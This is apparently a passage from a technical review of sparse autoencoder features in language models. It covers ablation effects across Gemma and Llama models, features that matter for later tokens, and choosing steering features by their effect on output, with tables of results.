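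The comparison favours the single-token features because Cho and colleagues measured only the logit of the token that each feature stands for. Removing a control feature for some other word should have little effect on that logit, and in practice it had almost none. But removing a control might have changed the whole output distribution just as much as removing a single-token feature. The result shows that a feature's direction determines which token it affects, but not that single-token features have more influence overall.

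The features came from GemmaScope and LlamaScope, two large public collections of autoencoders, and from BatchTopK, a community-made set named after its activation rule. In the table, "rank kept" is the share of features whose token stayed within twice its original logit-lens rank at the same layer after the removal. The last column counts the layers where removing features significantly changed a later layer's logit-lens reading.

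| Model | Autoencoders | Layers with significant damage | Median change in logit | Rank kept | Layers disrupting a later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% | 25 of 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% | 25 of 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% | 41 of 42 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% | 24 of 26 |
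| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% | 24 of 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% | 10 of 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% | 11 of 32 |

Most of the median changes are tiny, even where nearly every layer passes the significance test. The averages are larger because a few features produce much larger changes than the rest. For GemmaScope features in Gemma-2-2B, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last.

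Damage doesn't grow with depth in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average was −1.83 at layer 1, between −0.4 and −1.0 at most later layers, and only −0.11 at layer 30. In the Gemma models, early removals caused more total disruption in later layers than late removals did, partly because early layers have more layers after them.

Cho and colleagues call the LlamaScope features locally redundant because their tokens almost always kept their rank when the features were removed. Yet in Llama-3.1-8B these features also had by far the largest median effect on the final logit. The rank is measured at the layer where the feature is removed, before later layers process the change. An unchanged rank therefore shows that the rest of the residual stream is enough to support the token at that point, but the model may still need the feature.

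The LlamaScope results come only from Llama-based models, so they can't separate the effect of the autoencoder from that of the model. Comparisons within one model are more informative. Across 627 pairs of features for the same token in the same Gemma layer, removing BatchTopK features did more damage than removing GemmaScope ones. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 2.72 with BatchTopK and by 0.38 with GemmaScope.

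The average damage per feature also depends on how many features the autoencoder may use. In layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.152 logits when the autoencoder kept 25 features per token and 0.036 when it kept 100. Part of this drop is probably due to each feature being shorter when more are used. If features at right angles shared the same total squared length equally, using four times as many would halve the length of each, which would roughly halve the change in the logit. The damage fell to about a quarter, so the features must also have differed in direction or in how much they overlapped.

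The way Cho and colleagues selected the features could explain some of the damage, since a direction close to a token's embedding may affect that token whatever the feature represents. To check, they used as controls other features with directions as close to the embedding as they could find. Single-token features did significantly more damage than the controls in eight of nine layers tested. But in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features, although the controls' directions were still much less well aligned with the embedding.

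### Features stored for later tokens

A feature can have little effect on the next token because the model uses it further on. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, measure this by removing a feature at one position $i$ and recording the KL divergence at every later prediction. If $d_{i+1}$ is the divergence for the next token and $d_j$ the divergence for a later token $j$, their ratio is

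$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}.$$

Suppose removing a feature causes a divergence of 0.01 nats for the next token and 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 nats for the three after it. Then $Q$ is 4, and a test limited to the next token would miss four fifths of the total divergence. For small changes, each divergence grows with the square of the change's length, so $Q$ depends little on how strongly the feature fires. Because $Q$ is a ratio, it can be high even for a feature that has almost no effect on any token.

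Rofin and colleagues calculated $Q$ for autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Features with extremely high or low $Q$ tended to involve programming or other formal text. Code often requires a model to track structure, such as an open bracket, that becomes relevant many tokens later. Amplifying high-$Q$ features made the model write more code and punctuation, but amplifying low-$Q$ features did not.

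Rofin and colleagues tested whether features with a high $Q$ encode upcoming words by training linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the current residual vector. The maps relied less on high-$Q$ features than on low-$Q$ ones, so information stored for later use is evidently not the same as an early guess at the later tokens.

Such features arise in training because the loss at a later token sends gradients back through attention to earlier positions, which trains the model to compute information there that helps later predictions. When Rofin and colleagues blocked these gradients in small models trained on children's stories, the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes for grammatical features still worked about as well, so the models could learn simple syntax without these gradients.

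Some features may have no use at a given position, now or later. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it can compute a feature everywhere because the feature helps somewhere. Rofin and colleagues studied why a model trained on the board game Othello had learned to represent squares that didn't affect the next legal move. The loss on the next move had no detectable effect, the loss on later moves had a small effect, and weight sharing across positions had a larger one. The model represented these squares less accurately than the relevant ones, but still better than chance.

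### Choosing features by their effect

The distinction matters for steering, where developers amplify a feature to change what a model writes. According to the 2026 paper *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steering methods usually choose features by comparing activations on texts with and without the desired property and keeping the features that differ most. These features detect the property, but amplifying them does not necessarily produce it in the model's output.

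Arad and colleagues chose features by output score instead. They counted how many of a feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Using only features from later layers raised the average to about 0.8, so depth explains part of the gain. The test is also somewhat circular, because the output score and the count are both higher when a feature promotes the same tokens.

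AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It combines ratings of whether a text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The table gives the scores for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B.

| Features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, as rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
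| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original scores. Compared with their own rerun, selection improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

An explanation can likewise fit a feature's inputs but not its effects. *SAEExplainer* (2026) therefore tests explanations in both directions. One score measures whether new texts written to fit the explanation activate the feature. The other measures whether a language model judge can use the explanation to pick out the texts produced by amplifying the feature.

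*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared selecting features by their activation patterns with selecting them by their estimated effect in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The two methods can disagree. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly on that text, but changing it alone has no effect. Ordinary text can't reveal this difference because both coordinates always have the same value there.

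Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by an activation-based method barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the resulting change in the representation was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards to illustrate the contrast, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often.

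The broader tests cover eleven tasks, including factual recall and arithmetic, and estimate a feature's effect by attribution patching on the answer's log-probability. When removing a feature had some effect, this estimate predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear fit between the feature's activation and the answer was right in only 17% to 35%, worse than random guessing, partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The fit used only the last position in the prompt, where many of the features never fired.

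Guo and colleagues also chose sets of up to ten features per task and removed each set on new prompts. In every model and task, removing the sets chosen by estimated effect changed the answers more than removing those chosen by correlation, rank tests or the linear fit. The advantage remained after they divided the effects by the length of the change, so it did not come only from choosing stronger features. A more elaborate activation-based method did better than estimated effect in Gemma-2-2B, but worse in the other three models. None of these methods ranked features by activation strength alone, so the results don't conflict with the high correlation in Picozzi's test.

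The gradient estimate becomes less reliable as the change grows. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount equal to a feature's largest observed activation, the estimate nearly always had the right sign. At five times that amount, the error exceeded half the estimate's size for most features. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by adding up the gradient along the path from zero to the actual activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses them in eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, and accepts a calculation only if the features' contributions add up to within 1% of the measured change in loss. That check covers only the total, so the effect of removing a single feature can still differ from its calculated contribution.
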